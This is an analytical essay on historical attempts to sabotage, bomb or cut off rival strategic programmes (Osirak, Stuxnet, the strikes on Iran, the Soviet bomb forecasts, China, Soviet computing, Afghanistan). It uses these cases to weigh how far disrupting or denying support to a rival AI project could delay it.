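But Iraq found another route. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, concluded in 2011 that the raid had triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Before the raid, Iraqi scientists had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without a firm decision from the country's leaders. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein backed a larger effort to enrich uranium at home. This method was harder and slower, and the programme was badly run, but there were no French engineers or international inspectors to watch it. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to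 make a nuclear weapon. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme, and the inspectors found important sites that the bombers had missed.

Nobody can reliably estimate how long the Osirak raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, because that depends on what Iraq would have done otherwise. The raid gained several years if Iraq would have made a bomb with the reactor's plutonium in the 1980s, but it brought a bomb closer if the program would have kept drifting under inspection.

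Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. MIRI notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. American officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but sceptics pointed out that Iran replaced the broken machines and was making more enriched uranium at the end of 2010 than in 2009. Iran's output alone can't show which view is right, because it might have grown faster without the worm. Once security researchers exposed the worm in 2010, Iran could protect itself against it, so repeating the attack would have required a new weapon.

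### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. They began attacking again on 28 February 2026, and the war has continued on and off since.

Before the June 2025 campaign, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The campaign therefore added three to nine months. Two months of the second war added nothing, partly because the strikes mostly targeted Iran's conventional forces and partly because few nuclear targets remained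 that aircraft could safely destroy.

These figures measure how long Iran would need once it started, and it does not seem to have started. If it had begun work on a bomb in late June 2025, by the same estimate it would have finished between March and June 2026. In May 2026 the agencies still put it nine months to a year away. So the strikes, or the fear of more, have delayed Iran longer than the physical damage alone would explain. Of these cases, this is the best evidence for Hendrycks and Khoja's view that the threat of disruption can be enough. It is not conclusive, because Iran has always denied wanting a bomb and may have had other reasons to wait.

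Iran has not repaired the plants either. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to rebuild any damaged facility (WGAU's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026)). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reports that CNN saw no restoration at the three main sites but did see repairs at two others. One was Parchin, a military complex that the IAEA may not count as a nuclear facility.

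The other was Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. Bermudez (2026), *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction there in 2026 than ever before. Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the site's tunnels in the autumn of 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). Israel has an interest in that conclusion, but if the claim is true, Iran has not repaired its old plants because it is preparing a new one that bombs may not reach. Iran is also digging at a site halfway between Natanz and Isfahan. An analyst quoted in Cook (2026), *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, said it could be a missile base but that it was too early to tell.

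Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, its most valuable asset, probably survived the bombing. The IAEA estimates that Iran has about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs after a little more enrichment. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that most of it is in cylinders the size of scuba tanks, and that 265 to 287 kilograms may be in the tunnels at Isfahan. Like a model's weights, the uranium is easy to move, and keeping it spares its owner from repeating most of the work that went into making it. The unchanged estimate of nine months to a year suggests that more bombing will add little delay unless somebody removes or destroys this stockpile.

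Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told the Miami Herald that although knowledge cannot be bombed, "know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thinks the killings have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. If so, the true delay is longer than the intelligence estimate, but only a test or a defector would show how much longer.

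Iran's resolve seems intact. American analysts concluded in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reports that Western officials see a greater risk of a secret Iranian weapon now than before the first strikes. This is secondhand and deserves little weight by itself, though it fits what happened in Iraq.

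The bombing has also made Iran's nuclear program harder to monitor. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the first bombs fell. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

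### Why the oil campaign worked

Germany could do without half of its ball bearings for a while because it had stocks, substitutes and machines that survived. It had no substitute for aviation fuel, its fuel stocks were nearly gone within six months, and the fuel plants were too large and complicated to disperse. Iraq, by contrast, could do without the reactor it lost, and Iran kept its uranium.

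The Allies could also keep attacking the oil plants. By the summer of 1944 they had largely defeated the German air force, and they were already fighting a total war, so the twentieth raid on the Leuna plant carried no more political risk than the first. A state that sabotaged an AI project in peacetime would risk war with every attack, and it might not dare to attack a nuclear power a second time.

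The Allies could also see what their bombing had achieved. They photographed the plants from reconnaissance aircraft and learned from intercepted messages how short of fuel the German forces were, so the bombers could return when production restarted. But Israel lost sight of Iraq's programme after 1981, and inspectors have lost sight of much of Iran's. In both countries, the first attack weakened MAIM's first premise, that the attacker can see the project.

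A leading AI project's largest data centres resemble Leuna: enormous, easy to find and hard to disperse. Its weights and methods are more like Iran's uranium or Schweinfurt's machine tools. An attack on the data centres would delay the project for years only if the developer could not get new chips and the attacker could prevent a second project from growing in secret. A country with few chips would find a secret project hard to equip, because it would have to take chips from laboratories and companies, and foreign analysts might notice their sudden loss of computing power. It would not have to do this if it could replace its chips within a few weeks.

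## Why did the United States misjudge when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Two months before the test, American intelligence agencies had put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. General Leslie Groves, who led the wartime Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, had expected a country working alone to need 15 to 20 years.

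### What the monopoly was for

A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, or a larger amount of uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Separating uranium-235 takes enormous plants. To make plutonium, engineers load natural uranium into a reactor, use graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons, and then extract the plutonium chemically. Both routes start with uranium ore and require a great deal of industry. Groves told the Senate that the company building the plutonium works at Hanford had used over 10,000 subcontractors.

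In *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), Secretary of War Stimson told Harry Truman that no other country could catch up for some years, but that the lead would not last indefinitely. That September his deputy, Patterson, reported in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that the best-qualified experts expected a Soviet bomb in four to twenty years. He concluded that the United States should seek an agreement to prevent an arms race, which made sense whether the American monopoly lasted four years or twenty.

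Other policies did rely on the Soviet bomb being years away. Secretary of State James Byrnes opposed early talks. According to the *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), he felt closest to Groves's views and thought the government did not yet know enough to discuss international cooperation. Waiting carried little risk if the Soviet bomb was decades away. According to a foreword to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), the designers of containment, the policy of checking Soviet expansion, expected it to last perhaps 15 years. They assumed that the Soviets were about a decade from a usable weapon, which would let the United States rely mostly on diplomacy and economic aid. This assumption was load-bearing by RAND's definition, since after the Soviet test officials drafted NSC 68, a report that called for massive military spending.

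### The forecasts

The historian Michael Gordin, who wrote *Red Cloud at Dawn* about the American atomic monopoly, collects many of the forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces the official estimates by the CIA's analytical branch, the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE).

| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, leaders of wartime science | 3–4 years to reach the American position of 1944 |
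| September 1945 | Groves | About 10 years (1955) |
| October 1945 | Groves | 5–20 years (1950–65) |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | About 6 years (1951) |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15–20 years alone (1960–65), 5–7 with foreign help (1950–52) |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years (1951) |
| October 1946 | ORE | 1950–53 |
| December 1947 | ORE | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
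| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Committee of all the intelligence agencies | The same |

Bush and Conant came closest to the actual date. Their September 1944 estimate implies a rival bomb between mid-1948 and mid-1949, three to four years after the first American test in July 1945, if the rival started at once. They used the estimate to argue against relying on secrecy, and Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Biological Warfare* (2012) describes their warning to Stimson that it would not work as a long-term international solution.

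Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to expect a Soviet bomb later. Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues between the wars and thought them capable of working out the bomb. Groves gave more weight to how hard the factories had been to build. But physicists were not reliably better. Compton, who had run one of the project's main laboratories, was one example. Another was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos and in 1948 expected the Soviets to go without a bomb "for a long time to come". He later called this a bad guess.

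People who gave the same forecast could also mean different things by it. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Gordin notes that people who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, so the date they predicted kept getting later. Because many well-informed people gave the same number, they seemed to agree, although their reasons differed and sometimes conflicted.

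The Air Force, which would carry American bombs, favoured early dates for a Soviet bomb, and the Navy favoured later ones. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a summary of Gordin's book, names the Air Force as the only institution that got the date right. But Air Force intelligence also agreed to the joint estimates of 1948 and 1949, which did not show that it had ever expected a bomb sooner.

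### The uranium assumption

During the war Groves set up the Combined Development Trust, through which the United States and Britain bought up the world's uranium ore. In a December 1945 letter as the Trust's chairman, Groves (1945) put its members' share at 97% of the output of countries then producing uranium, not 97% of the world's known uranium, as Gordin describes it. Before the war uranium had served mainly as a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it. Groves could therefore infer little from a share of current output about how much uranium a determined government could find.

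According to the same letter, large low-grade deposits could come into use in ten years or more if cost were ignored, and Russia and Argentina had 65% of these. Groves thought the Soviets probably could not use their ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He was right to add that condition, because Stalin did disregard the costs. American ore could be more than 50% uranium, whereas Soviet ore often contained as little as 1–2%. Producing a ton of uranium takes at least two tons of 50% ore or 100 tons of 1% ore. Processing that much more ore is expensive, but a government can do it if it is willing to pay.

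The Soviets also obtained ore from territory their army reached in 1945. A State Department cover note to the July 1949 estimate gives the intelligence agencies' view of the Soviet supply at the time.

| Source | Uranium oxide, tons a year |
|---|---|
| Saxony, in Soviet-occupied Germany | 250–400 |
| Czechoslovakia | 200–250 |
| All sources outside the Soviet Union, including Poland and Bulgaria | 470–700 |
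| Total, including Soviet mines | 570–850 |

About four-fifths of the uranium ore came from outside the Soviet Union, but Moscow controlled most of this supply, so no Western embargo could stop it. The agencies estimated that the Soviets had most probably accumulated 1,325 tons of oxide, and at most 2,150. The lower amount would contain about 1,120 tons of uranium, about seven times the 150 or so tons in the first Soviet reactor built to make plutonium. By then a shortage of ore could limit how many bombs the Soviets made, but it could hardly delay the first one.

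The analysts did not always keep these two questions apart. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) reported that Soviet ore reserves were larger than previously thought and raised the estimate of the future stockpile. It left the date of the first bomb unchanged, although the supposed shortage of ore had been a main reason for expecting the bomb late.

Even in July 1949, American analysts expected the Soviets to exhaust the uranium deposits in Saxony in about a year. The mines there and in neighbouring Thuringia went on to produce more than 200,000 tons of uranium before they closed in 1990.

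### The industrial assumption

Groves also sought an outside opinion of Soviet industry. In May 1945, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*, he telephoned a senior official at DuPont, the chemical company that had built Hanford. The official recalled that workers at an ammonia plant DuPont had built in Moscow were so unskilled that they let the machinery "pound itself to death". He doubted that the Soviets would live long enough to build a plant like Hanford, even with the blueprints.

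On 1 June four executives gave their views to the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy. DuPont's president thought a plant like Hanford would take the Soviets at least four or five years, even with the basic plans. Westinghouse's president estimated about three years for a plant that separated uranium magnetically, if German scientists helped. Union Carbide's vice president estimated at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by pumping a uranium gas through millions of fine barriers. The committee concluded that the American lead in production was three to ten years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme.

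The Soviets found gaseous diffusion hard, and their first plant did not work properly until about 1951. But they also pursued plutonium, which succeeded first. They began building their first production reactor in 1946 and had it running by June 1948. Someone forecasting a rival's first bomb should give most weight to the rival's quickest route, since only one route has to work.

Groves's testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) is the clearest statement of the belief that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb quickly alone. He said a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, or five to seven with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, which made precision machinery. By help he meant exact designs, specifications and metallurgical processes. When the senators asked whether giving all this away would allow a much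 faster bomb, Groves said a much faster bomb would require sending American workers too.

The Soviets took four years. They had stolen some of the designs but had nothing like the open assistance Groves described, so even his estimate for a country with help was too long. He had underestimated Soviet industry and overlooked its sources of support.

Groves also misjudged how much effort the Soviet Union would put into building a bomb. He told the senators that no country was yet pursuing one nearly as vigorously as the United States had. Stalin had made it the top priority that August. He could take labour, steel and electricity from a ruined civilian economy, strip factories from occupied countries, and punish anyone who complained. Shamberg describes hundreds of institutes, design bureaus and plants working on the project, much of it in a secret city. Gordin thinks Groves missed this because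 he had judged what the Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances.

### How much did outside support matter?

Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, most importantly the physicist Klaus Fuchs, described to the Soviets the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. In a guide to the declassified documents, Burr (2009) says that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Soviet engineers could learn from the spies what worked, but they still had to produce very pure uranium and graphite and run a reactor.

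Captured uranium probably mattered about as much at the start. Soviet scientists found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, later recalled that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought the uranium had saved about a year.

Some German specialists contributed more than others to the Soviet bomb of 1949. Nikolaus Riehl's team, which had made uranium metal for the Third Reich, made it again at Elektrostal, near Moscow, and the metal went into Soviet reactors. Gustav Hertz, Manfred von Ardenne and others worked by the Black Sea on separating isotopes, which the 1949 bomb did not require because it used plutonium.

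If the time saved by espionage and the time saved by captured uranium do not overlap, the first Soviet test would have come two to three years later without them, between August 1951 and August 1952. This is still before the CIA's most probable date of mid-1953, and at least seven years before the start of the period Groves gave for a country working alone. Outside support therefore explains most of the CIA's error but only a small part of Groves's. This estimate assumes that the Soviets still had ore from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. Without it, they would have had to expand their own mines much faster, and the delay could have been longer.

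Much of the Soviet Union's domestic capacity existed before the war. Shamberg describes a Leningrad institute that extracted radium from Russian ore in 1922 and built Europe's first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. Radium occurs in uranium ore, so the radium industry was a sign that the country had some uranium. Foreign physicists had attended Soviet conferences on the atomic nucleus since 1933.

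### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The strongest evidence the CIA discounted came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer there reported that the works had begun making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to turn uranium compounds into metal. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made three to five tons a year. Only a nuclear programme could use so much calcium of such purity. In July an informant supplied shipping papers for three railway cars of the calcium bound for Riehl's plant.

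That much calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts inferred that the Soviets were building two large reactors, but decided that the Soviet uranium supply was not enough for them. They estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. At 60 tons a month, that supply would have lasted about 44 months, long enough to make a first bomb. The analysts nevertheless trusted the geological figures, which came from prewar surveys, and concluded that the Soviets had at most a very small reactor.

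They then calculated a worst case. The United States had taken 31 and a half months from its first reactor, in December 1942, to its first test. Adding the same period to June 1947 gave January 1950, which they called the absolute lower limit. In fact, the first Soviet reactor had started in Moscow on 25 December 1946. Counting from that date gives early August 1949, three weeks before the first Soviet test.

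This complicates a common explanation of the failure. Houghton blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do things as the Americans had, and Steury thinks American experience was not a valid basis for a timeline. In this calculation, the American timeline worked very well, and the error was in the starting date. The match may be partly luck, since the Soviets' weaker industry may have been offset by their knowing from the beginning that a bomb would work.

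By the end of 1947 ORE had abandoned its worst-case estimate and moved to later dates. Steury thinks this was probably because it believed commercial isolation would slow the Soviets. Western governments had restricted exports of equipment for uranium production, and in March 1948 the analysts assumed, with little independent evidence, that the restrictions were leaving Soviet plants short of laboratory instruments.

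The agencies also missed that the Soviets had chosen a graphite reactor, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains. By July 1949 the agencies had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but not even rumours of graphite pure enough for a reactor. They estimated that the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they were using only heavy water. The agencies had not ruled out graphite, and they had noticed a finished plant that looked designed to extract plutonium. But they suggested that they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets had built the plant before they had any material for it to process.

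### The case for the analysts

American analysts had little evidence. The CIA had no agents in the Soviet Union, and by March 1948 its field officers reported that no useful scientific information was coming out. Soviet officials hinted from 1947 that they had the secret of the bomb, but they had reason to say so whether or not it was true. Some evidence also suggested delay, since according to the 1948 estimate, the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947.

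ORE also warned its readers in 1946 that any estimate of Soviet production over the next ten years was "at best educated guesswork". Groves agreed when a senator called his figures a guess, though he added that the true answer might be 40 to 50 years. In October 1949 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. A congressman defended him by saying that nobody could get intelligence from Russia on demand.

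Hillenkoetter was comparing the test with the earliest date in the CIA's estimate, mid-1950. The committee's chairman read out the most probable date from the same estimate, mid-1953, which was wrong by nearly four years. Even the mid-1950 date was a failure, since the CIA had called a bomb by then only "remotely possible" and the Soviets tested theirs ten months before that date. The analysts admitted that they could not determine how far the project had got, but the dates they gave did not allow for that much uncertainty.

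The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates also gave little attention to the Soviet bomb. It wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and devoted none of them to the subject. In July 1950, five months after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist who had spied for the Soviets, the CIA still held that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the project.

The government had prepared to find out if the forecasts were wrong. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, ordered the air force to build a system for detecting foreign atomic explosions. Regular flights with filters to catch radioactive dust began only in the spring of 1949. On 3 September one of these aircraft, flying from Japan to Alaska, picked up traces of the Soviet test. On 20 September, while laboratories were still analysing the dust, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates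 issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the explosion three days later.

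## What happened to other rivals that were cut off?

The Soviet bomb is famous because the forecasts were so wrong, so it is a poor guide to how rivals usually fare without outside support. To make the selection fairer, this section chooses cases without regard to how they ended. It includes a case if a state relied on outside support or was trying to get it, somebody withdrew or denied that support, and somebody expected the loss to cripple the state or hold it back badly.

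| Case | Support lost | Expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Nitrate from Chile | No explosives by spring 1915 | A substitute in about nine months |
| United States, 1942 | About 90% of its natural rubber | Collapse of the war effort | Enough substitute in about two years |
| Britain, 1946 | American nuclear cooperation | No clear forecast | A bomb in just over six years |
| China, 1960 | Soviet nuclear experts | No bomb for 20 years | A bomb in just over four years |
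| Soviet computing, from 1949 | Western computers and the tools to make them | A lasting lag | The lag never closed |
| Afghanistan, 1989–92 | Soviet troops, then Soviet aid | Collapse soon after the troops left | Survived the first loss but not the second |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | American troops, air strikes and mechanics | Collapse in six to twelve months | Collapse before the last troops left |

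Britain meets the last part of the rule only weakly, because Congress wanted to protect secrets and had no wish to cripple an ally.

The times in the table are longer than the delays the cut-offs caused. China had no bomb in 1960 and would have needed some years to build one even if the Soviet experts had stayed. If it would otherwise have succeeded in 1962 or 1963, which is only a guess, their departure delayed it by a year or two.

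### The British and Chinese bombs

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, and their government expected the partnership to continue after the war. The American Atomic Energy Act ended it in August 1946. In January 1947, a small group of British ministers decided to build their own bomb, which Britain tested off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

Britain kept much of what it needed to build a bomb. About twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb. They knew how the American plutonium bomb worked. Britain also had uranium ore from the Congo, which it had bought jointly with the United States. But the Americans had kept the scientists away from the plutonium works at Hanford, so British engineers had to design their own reactors.

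The British bomb worked, but Britain could make very few. Its chiefs of staff had estimated in 1946 that it would need 200 by 1957, but it had only fourteen in 1956, and the air force had to borrow American bombs to make up the shortfall. The hurry also led to an accident in 1957, when one of the plutonium reactors caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farms. By then Britain needed a hydrogen bomb to keep up, because the United States had exploded one four weeks after the first British test. Britain successfully tested its own in November 1957, which helped to persuade the United States to resume cooperation the next year.

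The Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb in 1957, went back on the promise in 1959, and recalled its experts in the summer of 1960. Chinese accounts say that Soviet officials expected China to need twenty years to build a bomb alone, but China tested one on 16 October 1964.

The uranium for that bomb came from a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou, which China had begun in 1958 with Soviet designs and equipment. Chinese engineers had to finish a difficult plant and learn to run it, but they did not have to invent it. American intelligence photographed the plant and doubted that it was ready. In August 1964 analysts saw that the test site was nearly complete, but judged that China probably lacked the material for a test that year. They had discounted the calcium from Bitterfeld by much the same reasoning.

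China paid for its bomb during one of the worst famines in history. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated that the programme cost slightly more than the country's entire defence budgets for 1957 and 1958. China went on to test a full hydrogen bomb in June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic test. The same step had taken the United States more than seven years.

### Nitrogen and rubber

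In 1914, armies made explosives with nitric acid, and Germany made most of its nitric acid from nitrate mined in Chile. The British navy stopped the shipments as soon as war began. That autumn, German chemists warned that the army could run out of explosives by spring.

The chemical company BASF had opened a plant at Oppau a year earlier that made ammonia, a nitrogen compound, from air and hydrogen, and sold it as fertiliser. Carl Bosch, who had developed the plant, promised the army that his engineers could turn ammonia into nitric acid on a large scale, and by May 1915 they were doing so. Nitrate the army had captured in Antwerp helped cover the months until then. BASF then built a much larger ammonia plant at Leuna, where the Allies later bombed the fuel works.

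The acid was as good as acid made from Chilean nitrate. German farmers bore much of the burden, because nitrogen went into shells instead of their fields, and harvests fell.

The United States had a similar shock in early 1942, when Japan conquered the parts of Asia that grew most of the world's rubber. Stocks equalled about a year of normal use. In September, a committee led by the financier Bernard Baruch warned that the war effort and the economy would both collapse without a large new supply. The government rationed petrol and imposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, mainly to save tyres.

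The US government also spent about $700 million on synthetic rubber factories and had companies pool their patents. Annual output rose from some 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944, about as much rubber as the country had used each year before the war. The new rubber was good enough for car tyres, but makers of heavy truck tyres still had to mix in natural rubber from the stockpile. The main recipe had come from Germany before the war, through an agreement between Standard Oil and the chemical company IG Farben.

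Each country already had a working process for making a substitute when it lost its supply. Nobody had used either process on such a scale, because the imported material was cheaper.

### Soviet computers

The Soviet Union began close behind the leaders in computing. Its first stored-program electronic computer started work in 1951, two years after the first British one. The Soviet machine was the first of its kind in continental Europe, according to Seymour Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979). Governments then wanted a few large machines for scientific calculations, which Soviet engineers could build.

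From 1949, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. The gap between Soviet and American computer production widened when computers became a mass product. Goodman estimates that Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 computers of their main early model and its successor in about fifteen years. IBM made over 14,000 of one series between 1960 and 1963.

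In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to catch up by copying IBM's System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. It enlisted its East European allies and 70 to 80 institutes and factories. The copies, called Ryad, could run IBM's software, which had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars to write. But Goodman found that making the copies took as long as IBM had taken to develop the originals. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found that the first and second Ryad generations each reached customers seven to eight years after the IBM machines they imitated. Allowing for the number and quality of the machines would add about four years to the lag.

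The CIA put the Soviet lag at three to five years in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disks. Western and Japanese companies shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. Low output made Soviet manufacturing harder to improve, because manufacturers find the faults in a process by running it at high volume.

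The Soviet Union struggled to produce computer memory even after buying a whole factory. A Japanese company sold it a plant for making plated-wire memory, with enough documentation to build more such plants, and handed it over in Yerevan in December 1976. The company itself stopped making plated-wire memory that year. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits a year, but it produced fewer than eight million in its first eighteen months, less than 5% of its capacity for that period, because the Soviet metals used in the memory were poor.

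CoCom was only partly responsible for this. Its members often broke or bent the rules, and the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how Washington let Britain sell slower computers to the East to keep Britain in the group. Soviet agencies also bought a lot of restricted equipment illegally and then wasted it. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* reports that a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer.

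The Soviet economy was bad at using these machines. Planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many processors it made, so managers neglected disks, printers and repairs. Getting a replacement part could take a year, compared with hours or days in America. Goodman also points out that the Soviets did not use all the Western technology they could have had, partly because they kept their own specialists from travelling. East Germany and Hungary were under the same Western controls but had more contact with Western engineers, and he thought that for their size they might be better at computing than the Soviet Union. If he was right, the Soviet Union's self-imposed isolation caused some of its problems with computing.

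Cappiello (2010), a history thesis on the 1960s, concludes that policies on both sides widened the gap far more than anyone had anticipated. This seems fair, so we cannot tell from this case what controls would do to a country that organised its computer industry well. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom "worked" and later call its results mixed, which reflects the same difficulty.

The lag also hurt some users much more than others. Ordinary factories and offices went without computers, but the CIA thought the Soviets had enough for their most important military and civilian projects, as long as each project needed only a few.

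### Two Afghan governments

American forecasters have twice misjudged how long a dependent Afghan government would survive, first underestimating and later overestimating it. In March 1988 the intelligence agencies judged that Mohammad Najibullah's communist government would not last long after Soviet troops left, even with continued Soviet aid. The troops left in February 1989. Within months Najibullah's army defeated a major attack on the city of Jalalabad, and he stayed in power for three years after the withdrawal.

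After Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, President Najibullah still received Soviet weapons, fuel, food and money, worth perhaps $3 billion a year. In September 1991 Moscow and Washington agreed to stop supplying the two sides in the civil war from January 1992. Without fuel the air force could hardly fly, and Najibullah could no longer pay the militias that held the north for him. The strongest of them changed sides, and his government fell in April 1992. The forecasters had been right that he depended on the Soviet Union, but wrong that he could not survive without its troops.

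The Afghan government that fell in 2021 was still receiving American money, but it was losing American troops, most of the air strikes and the mechanics who maintained its aircraft. In June 2021 American intelligence reportedly estimated that the government would last six to twelve months after the withdrawal. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, two weeks before the last American soldiers left.

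The United States spent nearly $90 billion over twenty years on Afghan forces that were supposed to become self-sufficient. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), explains why they did not. The United States modelled them on its own forces, with an air force at the centre, and whenever Afghan units struggled, American troops supplied the air support, transport or intelligence. This won battles but deprived the Afghans of practice. The best rating any Afghan unit could earn during the handover was "independent with advisors".

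Nobody expected the Afghan air force to maintain itself before 2030. Besides providing firepower, it delivered supplies that the army could not move fast enough by road. After the foreign mechanics left in May and June 2021, fewer aircraft could fly, and units ran short of ammunition, food and water. The Taliban offered them terms, and many surrendered. From 6 August, 33 of the 34 provinces fell in ten days.

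The lack of mechanics was one of several causes. Afghan officers told SIGAR that the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban had convinced soldiers they would lose, and President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders with loyalists. SIGAR worked without help from the Defense and State Departments, and the Defense Department disputed some of its conclusions.

The weakness of the Afghan air force, at least, was predictable from the inspector general's earlier work. PBS's *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout* reports that he told the Defense Department in January 2021 that the air force could not survive an American withdrawal. An audit by his office, SIGAR, also urged commanders to finish a plan for keeping aircraft flying if the contractors had to leave.

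### Why a success rate would mislead

Four of the seven states recovered (57%), but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 90%. That interval also assumes the cases were drawn at random, but recoveries attract more attention than failures. Suppose 30 of every 100 states recover, and historians write about 80% of the recoveries but only 20% of the failures. A reader would find 24 recoveries and 14 failures, and conclude that 63% of states recover.

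The recovery rate also depends on the deadline. Four of the seven recovered within ten years, but only Germany did so comfortably within two, with the American rubber programme a borderline case. Amodei's plan needs one to two years of delay, so the British and Chinese bombs, which people often cite against such plans, would have come too late to disrupt a plan like it.

Some cases fit neither column. In the summer of 1941 the United States stopped selling oil to Japan, which bought most of its oil there. Japan's synthetic fuel plants produced only a fraction of what it needed. About four months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Japan did depend on foreign oil, and the embargo made war more likely.

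### What the recoveries had in common

The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb in four years but failed to catch up in computing after forty years of trying. Both efforts took place under the same party and the same kind of planning, so Soviet institutions alone can't explain the different results.

One difference is that the bomb was a fixed target. A bomb of the 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1952, so Britain and the Soviet Union gained most of what they wanted by reaching a standard that the Americans had already left behind. Computers kept improving. A state that starts copying each machine when it goes on sale, and takes seven years over it, will always be seven years behind. If performance doubles every two years, its new machines will be

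2^(7/2) ≈ 11

times slower than the leader's. To close the gap it must copy faster than the leader innovates, or develop something of its own.

The quantity needed also matters, though less than it first appears. A handful of bombs changes a country's position, whereas an economy needs computers in every factory. But Germany made nitric acid and America made rubber in enormous quantities. Once their engineers had a working process, they could keep building the same plant because the product would not be obsolete in three years. Mass production seems to become a serious obstacle when the product also keeps changing.

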